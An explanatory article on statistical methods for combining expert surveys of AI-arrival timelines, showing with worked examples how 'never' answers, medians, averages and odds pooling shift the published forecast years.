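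A better form could show respondents the contradiction while they can still resolve it. In another part of Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, people divided 100% among five possible effects of HLMI on humanity, and the page showed the running total in green if it equaled 100% and in red otherwise. A timeline survey could do the same with "by 2050", "between 2050 and 2100", "after 2100" and "never".

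## Averaging everyone's distribution or taking the median

Once every respondent has a curve, the analyst has to combine hundreds of curves into one, usually by averaging them or taking their median. The choice matters a lot when some respondents think the milestone will never arrive.

In an imaginary group of five people, Ada, Ben and Cleo are sure that a milestone will arrive within 100 years but disagree about when. Dan and Eve are sure that it never will.

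| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 40% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Cleo | 5% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Dan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eve | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | 9% | 24% | 36% | 50% | 60% |
| **Median** | 5% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |

The average reaches 50% after 50 years and never rises above 60%. The median is the same as Cleo's curve, because Dan and Eve always give the lowest probabilities and Cleo the next lowest. Without Dan and Eve, the median would be Ben's curve, so including them moves the median's 50% point from 25 years away to about 37. But the median still reaches 100%, even though 40% of the group are certain of "never".

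### Combining by probability or by date

Both rows combine the probabilities people give for the same date. An analyst can instead choose a probability and combine the dates at which people's curves reach it. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the first approach vertical combining and the second horizontal combining, after their directions on a graph with dates along the bottom.

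For n people with distributions F₁ to Fₙ, the vertical average is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

This is the average of distributions, or linear pool, that Grace and colleagues used for the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. If Qᵢ(p) is the earliest date at which person i's curve reaches probability p, the horizontal average is

Q̄(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n.

Ada, Ben and Cleo reach 50% after about 17, 25 and 37 years, which averages to 26. Dan and Eve never reach it, so the average for all five is infinite. The average is also infinite at any other probability.

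Horizontal averaging is a reasonable option for forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, where every answer is finite. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that it gives the same mean as vertical averaging but a narrower curve. Cooke objects in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022) that the curve can be too narrow. Taylor and Meng describe results in which horizontal averaging did better for macroeconomic surveys but vertical averaging did better across many studies of expert judgment. For AI timelines, though, Adamczewski found that very late dates inevitably dominate a horizontal average, even when they are finite.

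### The geometric mean of odds

Another vertical method combines odds instead of probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is 4 to 1. The analyst multiplies the n respondents' odds for a date, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it beat both the average and the median in two large empirical evaluations. It also responds more to differences between small probabilities. In an example from Adamczewski, one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If the second person's answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

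However, a probability of zero means odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the whole group's odds zero. Dan's answers alone would make the group's probability 0% for the first 50 years in the table. At 100 years the result is undefined, because it multiplies the infinite odds of Ada, Ben and Cleo by the zero odds of Dan and Eve.

Adamczewski couldn't apply the method to the 2023 survey because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Computer arithmetic adds a bias, since a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. More careful arithmetic could fix the rounding, but it wouldn't help with the many respondents who typed 0% or 100% themselves.

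An analyst can avoid the zeros by winsorizing the answers, which means replacing any that fall outside chosen limits with the limits themselves. The result then depends heavily on the limits. These are the five people's combined probabilities at 30 years, where the ordinary average is 36%:

| Lowest and highest probabilities allowed | Geometric mean of odds at 30 years |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 35% |
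| 1% and 99% | 17% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 8% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 3% |

Dan and Eve said 0% each time, and the number the analyst substitutes for 0% changes the group's forecast more than tenfold. Adamczewski rejected winsorizing for headline results because choosing the limits is so subjective, but he used it to show how little weight the ordinary average gives to extreme answers. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary average roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with answers winsorized at 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% years.

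Trimming, which removes extreme answers, has a similar problem. If the analyst drops the highest and lowest of the five probabilities at each date and averages the other three, the group's curve levels off at 67% instead of 60%. Dropping two from each end leaves only the median, which rises to 100%. Taylor and Meng also describe trimming from the middle, which researchers use to widen a forecast. Removing the middle answer here would make the curve level off at 50%.

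### How high each curve can rise

Dan and Eve are extreme cases. More often, a respondent gives "never" some probability πᵢ, and that person's curve can't rise above 1 − πᵢ. Averaging over everyone gives

F̄(t) ≤ 1 − π̄,

where π̄ is the group's average never probability. If π̄ is above 10%, the average of distributions has no 90% year, and if it is above 50%, there is no 50% year either.

Each of the other methods has its own upper limit. Suppose five people give "never" probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%, and the fifth then raises theirs to 100%.

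| Method | Ceiling | With a highest π of 80% | With a highest π of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of distributions | 1 − average π | 75% | 71% |
| Median of distributions | 1 − median π | 90% | 90% |
| Average of dates | 1 − highest π | 20% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of everyone's eventual odds | 86% | 0% |

When dates are averaged, the combined probability that AI ever arrives can't exceed the most doubtful person's. With the geometric mean of odds, that person has a moderate influence if they give "never" an 80% chance, but if they give it 100%, the combined probability of arrival is zero. The change from 80% to 100% lowers the average probability by a few points and leaves the median unchanged.

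The median is stable only until the doubters become a majority. If every respondent is certain about whether the milestone will arrive, an increase from 49% to 51% in the share who say it won't lowers the average's ceiling from 51% to 49% and the median's from 100% to 0%.

If the curves in Dreksler and colleagues' survey on subjective experience in AI had accounted for the "never" answers, their average would have leveled off at 71% for the researchers and 63% for the American public. Their median would have leveled off at 90% for the researchers and 75% for the public.

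In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average of the respondents' distributions would level off somewhere between 82% and 96%, so we can't tell whether it would ever reach 90%. The median of the distributions would reach 90%, because 142 of the 170 respondents gave a date for 90%.

None of these ceilings applies to gamma curves, which always approach 100%.

### When the two medians agree

An analyst can take the median of people's probabilities at each date, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did, or the median of their dates at each probability. Hora and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that both give the same curve under certain conditions. Adamczewski relied on this property but wasn't sure it was a theorem, so he asked readers for a proof or counterexample. Taylor and Meng prove that the property holds for an odd number of continuous, strictly rising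 curves.

This follows from counting. With five people, the median probability for 2050 is at least 50% if three or more of them give 2050 at least a 50% chance. They are the same people whose 50% years are 2050 or earlier, so the median 50% year must also be 2050 or earlier. The argument works for any date, any probability and any odd number of people.

It also works for curves that level off, as long as the analyst ranks "never" after every date. It also works for curves that flatten for a while and then rise again, if the analyst always uses the earliest date at which a curve reaches the chosen probability.

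With an even number of people, the median is usually the average of the two middle answers, and the median of probabilities can then differ from the median of dates. If Ben leaves the group, the middle probabilities at each date belong to Cleo and one of the two people certain of "never". The median probability is half of Cleo's, so it reaches 50% after 100 years and stays there. The middle 50% years are 37 years away and "never", so the median date is infinite.

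An analyst can make the two medians agree again by taking the higher of the two middle probabilities and the earlier of the two middle dates. The choice of convention usually makes little difference in a survey of 1,714 people, because the two middle answers tend to be almost the same, but it could matter if the group splits evenly into two camps.

### Mean and median in the 2023 survey

Adamczewski's preferred summary of the 2023 survey gives quite different dates from the published one.

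| Group curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL 50% year is the published one. The other two FAOL years come from Adamczewski's reconstruction, which puts the 50% year at 2110.)

The bottom row differs from the others in three ways. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions with equal weight because he considered the gap between HLMI and FAOL largely an effect of wording. He replaced gamma curves with flexible ones, which had little effect on the group curve, and he took the median instead of the average.

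Combining the questions can't explain everything, as the 80% years show. An equally weighted average of the HLMI and FAOL curves would lie between them at every date, so it would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843. In 2110, the HLMI curve is at 80% and the reconstructed FAOL curve is at 50%, so their average is 65%. The combined median had already reached 80% in 2103. Since the flexible curves change so little, most of that difference must come from taking the median.

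In 2048 the combined median is lower than the average instead. The HLMI average is just over 50% and the FAOL average is just under 20%, so averaging the two gives about 35%, while the combined median is 20%.

Adamczewski also made plots that change only how the distributions are combined. They keep the gamma curves and the squared-error fit, and compare the average with the median for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In all six cases, the median starts below the average and later overtakes it, so the median curve is steeper and makes the forecast look more certain.

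The histograms behind the FAOL curves show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low probability, and a minority with high probabilities pulls the average well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2200, the median is higher than the average. For 2500, most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived, but a sizable group of doubters holds the average down. That group presumably includes people who wrote "never" or gave 0% at every date.

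HLMI follows the same pattern, but the answers are less lopsided and never split into two such distinct clusters.

When forecasts fall into two clusters of similar size, the median can change sharply if a few people switch clusters. Suppose 45% of a group give a milestone a 95% chance by some date and the other 55% give it 2%. The average is 44% and the median is 2%. If a tenth of the whole group then moves from the low cluster to the high one, the average rises to 53% and the median rises to 95%.

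How analysts treat doubters can affect the median too. About 7% of respondents to the FAOL question gave it a 0% chance even at 50 years. If an analyst left them out, the new median would be the 53.5th percentile of the original answers. This changes the median only slightly when opinion is spread evenly, but it could change it a lot around 2100, when the middle of the group may lie between the clusters.

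Adamczewski recommends plotting the range of opinion along with the median, and he is much more confident about this than about the median itself. In his combined results for 2103, the median probability is 80%, but a quarter of respondents are at 25% or below. These figures also limit what the average could be. Even if everyone else's answers were as high as possible, the average would be no more than

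(25% × 25%) + (25% × 80%) + (50% × 100%) = 76%.

The median is therefore above the average in 2103, whatever the exact shape of the distribution.

For readers who want a single sentence, he suggests one that names 2048 to 2103, when the median curve rises from 20% to 80%, as the period in which experts consider full automation likeliest to become possible. Averaging the same answers would give a wider range, so this sentence leaves out much of the disagreement his plot shows.

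### The case for the average

The averaged distribution gives the chances of each outcome if you pick a respondent at random and then draw a date, or "never", according to that person's forecast. The chance of drawing 2050 or earlier is the group's average probability for that period, and the chance of drawing "never" is the average probability of "never". Everyone counts equally, and a person who moves from 10% to 60% on "never" changes the result whether or not their forecast is near the middle of the group.

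Averages also add up, which medians often don't. Imagine three people who divide 100% among three outcomes:

| | By 2100 | After 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second person | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Third person | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Median of each column | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The median answers for the separate outcomes total only 50%. Taking the median of the distributions instead makes the total 100%, but it gives "after 2100" a probability of 70%, because the median probability is 20% by 2100 and 90% for the milestone ever happening. Only one of the three people thinks "after 2100" is likely, and the median answer for it is 20%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used averages for its questions about competing AI scenarios because averages keep the total at 100%.

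Under four common scoring rules, the average forecast also never scores worse than the group's members do on average, a result that Taylor and Meng credit Lichtendahl and colleagues with proving. The squared-error scores for the original five people at 100 years would be as follows, where lower is better.

| Forecast | If the milestone has arrived | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Average of distributions, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
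| Median of distributions, 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average score of the five people | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The median does better than the average if the majority is right and much worse if the majority is wrong. Here the median can do worse than picking one of the five forecasters at random, but the average can't.

The main objection is that averages tend to be underconfident. Suppose two people start out giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds independent evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the two odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is 80%. If the two had read the same evidence, 80% would be correct. AI researchers share much of their evidence, so the underconfidence in a timeline survey may be smaller than this example suggests.

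An average also doesn't show whether individual respondents are uncertain or disagree with each other. A figure of 60% could mean that everyone gives the milestone a 60% chance, or that three people are certain it will happen and two are certain it won't. The averaged FAOL curve passes 50% in the early 2110s, shortly after a date for which respondents' estimates fell into two clusters, so few respondents may have thought the chance was near 50% at that point.

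### The case for the median

The median is easy to calculate, and a few strange answers usually have little effect on it. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' predictions of deaths in the United States, began by averaging quantiles and switched to the median in July 2020. The median would also protect a timeline survey against bad curve fits, as long as only a few people's distributions were badly fitted.

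Taking the median also has some theoretical support. Hora and colleagues found that when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median of their distributions is better calibrated than the average. Experts are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Taylor and Meng add that the median is still too wide in that case, but less so than the average.

This result is little help with a group like the five people above, because Ada and Dan can't both be well calibrated. Events that a well-calibrated person gives a 100% chance always happen, and events they give a 0% chance never do, but Ada gives 100% and Dan gives 0% to the same milestone. The large clusters near 0% and 100% for FAOL suggest that many respondents are overconfident in one direction or the other, in which case a wider group forecast is an advantage.

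Past accuracy can't settle the question yet. Taylor and Meng could compare methods on thousands of outcomes because they had 84 weeks of COVID-19 forecasts for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, but HLMI will arrive at most once. The timeline surveys also ask about narrower tasks, and the ones AI has since mastered could provide a partial test. However, a method that works well for tasks a few years away might not work for a milestone that many people think will never arrive.

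Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the average as "very low", though he rates its effect on the results as high. He calls the average a reasonable option and says he chose the median only because it gives the same answer for probabilities and dates.

For a survey with many "never" answers, the average is the better default. The highest probability the averaged curve reaches shows roughly how much doubt there is. The median can be the same whether doubters make up 5% or 45% of the group, if they all give the lowest probabilities and the people around the middle agree. The median, shown with the 25th and 75th percentiles, is more useful for describing the middle respondent.

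### Pooling in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Murphy and colleagues publish both kinds of summary. For many questions, they ask panelists for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. They fit a curve to each person's three answers, using a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, or a gamma distribution if it has only one. They then take a weighted average of the curves, which they call a pooled distribution.

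One question asked what share of work hours in the United States generative AI will assist in 2030.

| Summary of the experts' answers | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% |
| Median of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% | 28% |

The pooled range is wider because it includes the experts' disagreement about where the middle lies. Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of the pooled variance on this question to the experts' own uncertainty and 47% to differences between experts. They warn that a pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, and that its tails may be unreliable because nobody gave percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th.

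Their method would need changes to handle "never". They fit each curve by minimizing squared errors in the quantity itself. This works for a share of work hours but fails for dates, because a 75th percentile of "never" would produce an infinite error. The variance of the date is also unusable once anyone gives "never" a positive probability.

An analyst can still separate uncertainty from disagreement by looking at one date at a time. If pᵢ is person i's probability that the milestone has arrived by then, and p̄ is the group's average,

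p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The first term on the right measures individual uncertainty and the second measures disagreement. For the five people at 100 years, the total is 0.24, all of it disagreement. If all five had said 60%, the total would be the same, but all of it would be individual uncertainty.

The two-part AGI question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to the same panel in 2026 would make pooling easier. An analyst could fit a curve to each person's conditional forecast, multiply it by that person's probability that AGI arrives before 2100, and average the results. In 2100 the pooled curve would equal the average of those probabilities. The institute's headline figure of 80% is the median of those probabilities, and the average could be well below it if a minority of the experts gave AGI very little chance.

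## One panel put through every method

The invented panel below has five members, whose views vary more than those of Ada, Ben and the others in the previous section. Each figure is the probability, in percent, that a panelist gives to a milestone arriving by that date.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
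| C | 5 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of all five** | 15 | 33 | 48 | 62 | 67 | 70 |
| **Average without E** | 18.75 | 41.25 | 60 | 77.5 | 83.75 | 87.5 |

E is certain that the milestone will never arrive. D gives "never" a 40% chance and C gives it 10%.

### The 50% year

Panelists A, B, C and D reach 50% in 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2100, and E never does. An analyst who combines dates needs only these five answers. If the analyst leaves E out, the median is 2045, midway between B's and C's dates. If the analyst ranks E last, the median is C's date, 2050.

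The mean of the four dates is 2055, fifteen years later than it would be without D. If the analyst enters E's answer as the year 5000, the last one on Müller and Bostrom's menu, the mean is

(2030 + 2040 + 2050 + 2100 + 5000) / 5 = 2644.

With a placeholder of 100,000,000 years for E's "never", the mean would be about 20 million years away. If E's answer counts as infinity, there is no finite mean.

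To average the distributions, the analyst has to find where the group curve crosses 50%, which usually happens between two dates in the table. With a straight line between a probability p₁ at date t₁ and p₂ at date t₂, the curve reaches p at

t = t₁ + (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁) × (t₂ − t₁).

The average of all five is 48% in 2050 and 62% in 2075, so it reaches 50% in about 2054 (2050 + (2/14) × 25). Without E, the average is 41.25% in 2040 and 60% in 2050, so it reaches 50% in about 2045 (2040 + (8.75/18.75) × 10).

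For a conditional forecast, the analyst divides the average curve by its ceiling of 70%. The conditional 50% year is then the year the original curve reaches 35%, which is 2040 + (2/15) × 10, or about 2041. E does not affect this result, because leaving E out raises the curve and its ceiling in the same proportion.

| Method | 50% year |
|---|---|
| Average of distributions, assuming the milestone happens | 2041 |
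| Median of dates, without E | 2045 |
| Average of distributions, without E | 2045 |
| Median, with E | 2050 |
| Average of distributions, with E | 2054 |
| Mean of dates, without E | 2055 |
| Mean of dates, with E at the year 5000 | 2644 |
| Mean of dates, with E at infinity | None |

The conditional forecast also has a second version. The analyst could first work out each person's own conditional forecast, in which D's 10% by 2040 becomes 17%, and then average the forecasts of the four people who have one. That gives 2043, which is later than the first version's date because D now counts as much as A, whereas the first version gives people less weight if they doubt that the milestone will happen.

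The geometric mean of odds puts the 50% year between 2044 and 2045 without E. With E, the group's probability is zero until A reaches 100% in 2075, and undefined from then on.

### The 80% year

At 80%, D also has no date, because D's curve never rises above 60%. Leaving out "never" answers is therefore no longer the same as leaving out only E. An analyst who drops "never" answers separately at each level, as Müller and Bostrom did, would drop D as well.

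| Method | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|
| Median of dates, "never" left out at each level | 2045 | 2056 |
| Mean of dates, "never" left out at each level | 2055 | 2061 |
| Average of distributions, assuming the milestone happens | 2041 | 2064 |
| Median of distributions, without E | 2045 | 2069 |
| Average of distributions, without E | 2045 | 2085 |
| Median of distributions, with E | 2050 | About 2088 |
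| Average of distributions, with E | 2054 | Never |

The mean of dates rises by only six years between the two levels because D's 2100 is included in the first mean but not the second. A reader would think the panel expected little time to pass between an even chance and a strong one.

The median with E follows C's curve, which reaches 80% halfway between 2075 and 2100. Without E, the median is the average of B's and C's probabilities, which is 62.5% in 2050 and 85% in 2075, so it reaches 80% in 2069. The average of distributions reaches 80% in 2085 without E but levels off at 70% with E.

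### Why the late part of the curve moves most

Here is how much later the averaged curve reaches each probability when the analyst includes E:

| Probability | Without E | With E | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years |
| 35% | 2037 | 2041 | 4 years |
| 50% | 2045 | 2054 | 9 years |
| 65% | 2057 | 2090 | 33 years |
| 80% | 2085 | Never | – |

Including E lowers the average by a fifth of its value at every date. The drop is 4 percentage points in 2030, from 19% to 15%, and 17 points in 2100, from 84% to 67%.

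The curve also flattens as it rises. Without E, it climbs by almost two percentage points a year in the 2040s but by only a quarter of a point a year after 2075. A one-point gap therefore corresponds to about six months in the 2040s and four years at the end of the century.

The median moves for a different reason. Including E shifts it from the midpoint between B's and C's years to C's year, and the gap between those two years grows from 10 years at 50% probability to 31 years at 80%.

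### How much the wording matters

Apart from the two means that include E, every method in the first table gives a 50% year between 2041 and 2055. The wording of a question can make a larger difference than this 14-year range. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the 50% year for HLMI was 2040 among people given fixed probabilities and 2057 among people given fixed years. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within one definition at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap in the survey they cite.

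The format also affects forecasts of much narrower milestones. Adamczewski compared answers about when machines could replace retail salespeople. People asked how likely this was by fixed years gave a median answer of a 50% chance by 2043. When others were given fixed probabilities and asked for the year, about 85% named 2043 or earlier for a 50% chance.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, and it also grows along the curve:

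| Probability | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

(The 20% and 80% years are from Adamczewski's analysis, and the others are the published ones.)

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the FAOL year should be about the same as the HLMI year or earlier. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the FAOL year is so much later, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs would be automated and name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

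A third question produced an even earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

For this question, answering that an area has made no progress amounts to answering "never". Three people gave that answer. Calculating their timelines would have meant dividing by zero, so the researchers changed the zeros to about a billionth. This puts human-level performance extremely far away for those three people, but it doesn't affect the median.

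A wording effect is less of a problem for comparisons over time, as long as the wording stays the same. The HLMI year moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, less than the 17-year gap between question formats, but both surveys split respondents evenly between the formats. A rule for "never" answers is also less of a problem if it stays the same from survey to survey, although the share of those answers can still change.

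### When "never" matters more than wording

The effect of "never" on the averaged curve depends mostly on how many people are certain of it. Suppose a larger panel contains equal numbers of people like A, B, C and D, plus some share of people like E.

| Share certain of "never" | 50% year | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2045 | – |
| 1% | 2045 | About 3 months |
| 5% | 2046 | 1 year |
| 10% | 2048 | 3 years |
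| 20% | 2054 | 9 years |
| 30% | 2066 | 22 years |
| 40% | 2098 | 54 years |
| 43% | Never | – |

About 27% of this panel would have to be certain of "never" to move the 50% year by 17 years, which is how far the change of format moved it for HLMI. Moving it by 69 years would take between 40% and 43%.

Only about 0.5% of the people given fixed probabilities for HLMI in 2023 seem to have written "never", so the wording of that survey mattered far more than its rule for "never". The effect for FAOL is less clear, because about 7% of everyone who answered gave it a 0% chance within 50 years. If their fitted curves are still near zero in the 2110s, leaving those people out would make the 50% year at least seven years earlier. This estimate uses the average slope of Adamczewski's reconstructed curve between 2051 and 2110, but the curve is probably flatter near 2110. The true shift could therefore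 be twice as large, which is still much less than 69 years.

How "never" answers are handled can matter more than question wording when the published figure is a 90% year. Leaving them out moved Müller and Bostrom's 90% year by an estimated 26 years, but their 50% year by only about two. The handling can also matter more for milestones that many people consider impossible. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey on subjective experience in AI, the average probability of "never" was 29% among researchers and 37% among the public. On the panel above, averages that high would move the 50% year by about 20 years or more.

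The two effects can't always be separated, because a form's wording, including whether it has a "never" box, also affects how many people answer "never".

### What a published forecast should state

Someone who reads only that the panel's 50% year is 2045 can't tell whether E was included, or whether the year is a median or comes from an average of distributions.

One useful figure is the number of "never" answers at each probability level. On a form that asked for 10%, 50% and 90% years, this panel would give one "never" at 10%, one at 50% and at least two at 90%. C's curve is at 85% in 2100 and eventually approaches 90%, so C might name a very late date or answer "never". A single total would hide that D has a 50% year but no 90% year. If the form asks for probabilities instead of dates, the equivalent is the number of people who gave 0% at every date and, ideally, each person's probability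 that the milestone will ever happen.

Another is the number of people behind each figure, along with how many skipped the question. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in the 2023 survey answered it. The most-skipped question, which 90% answered, asked how many years it would be until machines could do the job of an AI researcher. If everyone who skipped it meant "never", the median for everyone who saw the question would be the 56th percentile of the recorded answers. AI Impacts does a similar worst-case calculation for its questions on human extinction, assuming that the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least concerned. Surveyors could easily do the same for dates.

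Readers also need to know what the year is conditional on, if anything. The panel's 2041 is conditional on the milestone happening, while the 2023 survey's HLMI year is conditional on science continuing without major disruption. The pooling rule matters too, because the panel's 80% year is about 2088 with one rule and "never" with another, even when both include E.

Finally, a forecast should give more than one point on the curve. Adamczewski urges people not to reduce the 2023 survey to its 50% year. He recommends giving the 20% and 80% years and, where there is room, the range that covers the middle half of respondents. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, his median is 20%, but the middle half of answers ranges from 1% to 60%.

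This is good advice, but it doesn't show how many people said "never". For this panel, it would give a 20% chance by about 2038 and an 80% chance by about 2088, with the middle half of answers at the later date ranging from 45% to 98%, which leaves out E. The middle half can leave out almost a quarter of a group at the low end, so readers still need the number of "never" answers.

Adamczewski also recommends combining HLMI and FAOL into one headline forecast, partly because articles that report one of the two dates usually leave out the other. He points out that the published curves already combine two formats that give very different answers. But a combined year hides the 69-year gap, which is one of the best reasons to distrust any single date from the survey. He agrees that the separate results should be available too, but printing them beside the combined one would be better.

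Three surveys disclose different parts of this information:

| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" answers | Count at each level | Coding rule but no count | Median probability of AGI before 2100 |
| Denominator | Total replies | People answering each question | Not in the article's text |
| Condition | No major disruption; the summary doesn't say that "never" is left out | No major disruption, for HLMI only | Stated in the text but not in the heading |
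| Pooling rule | Median of dates | Average of gamma curves | Medians |
| Points on the curve | 10%, 50%, 90% | 10%, 50% and a plotted curve | 25%, 50%, 75%, all conditional |

Grace and colleagues give a nearly full account. They report how many answers they excluded for each reason and have posted their anonymized data, so adding a count of "never" answers would take little work. They also note that the 2022 survey's HLMI year moved from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

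AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In an AI Impacts FAQ published on October 31, 2025, Katja Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have been released as of early December 2026. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used different placeholders for "never". Once the 2024 results are out, a table of "never" answers for all three years, at each probability level and in each format, would show whether researchers' doubts have changed along with their predicted dates.
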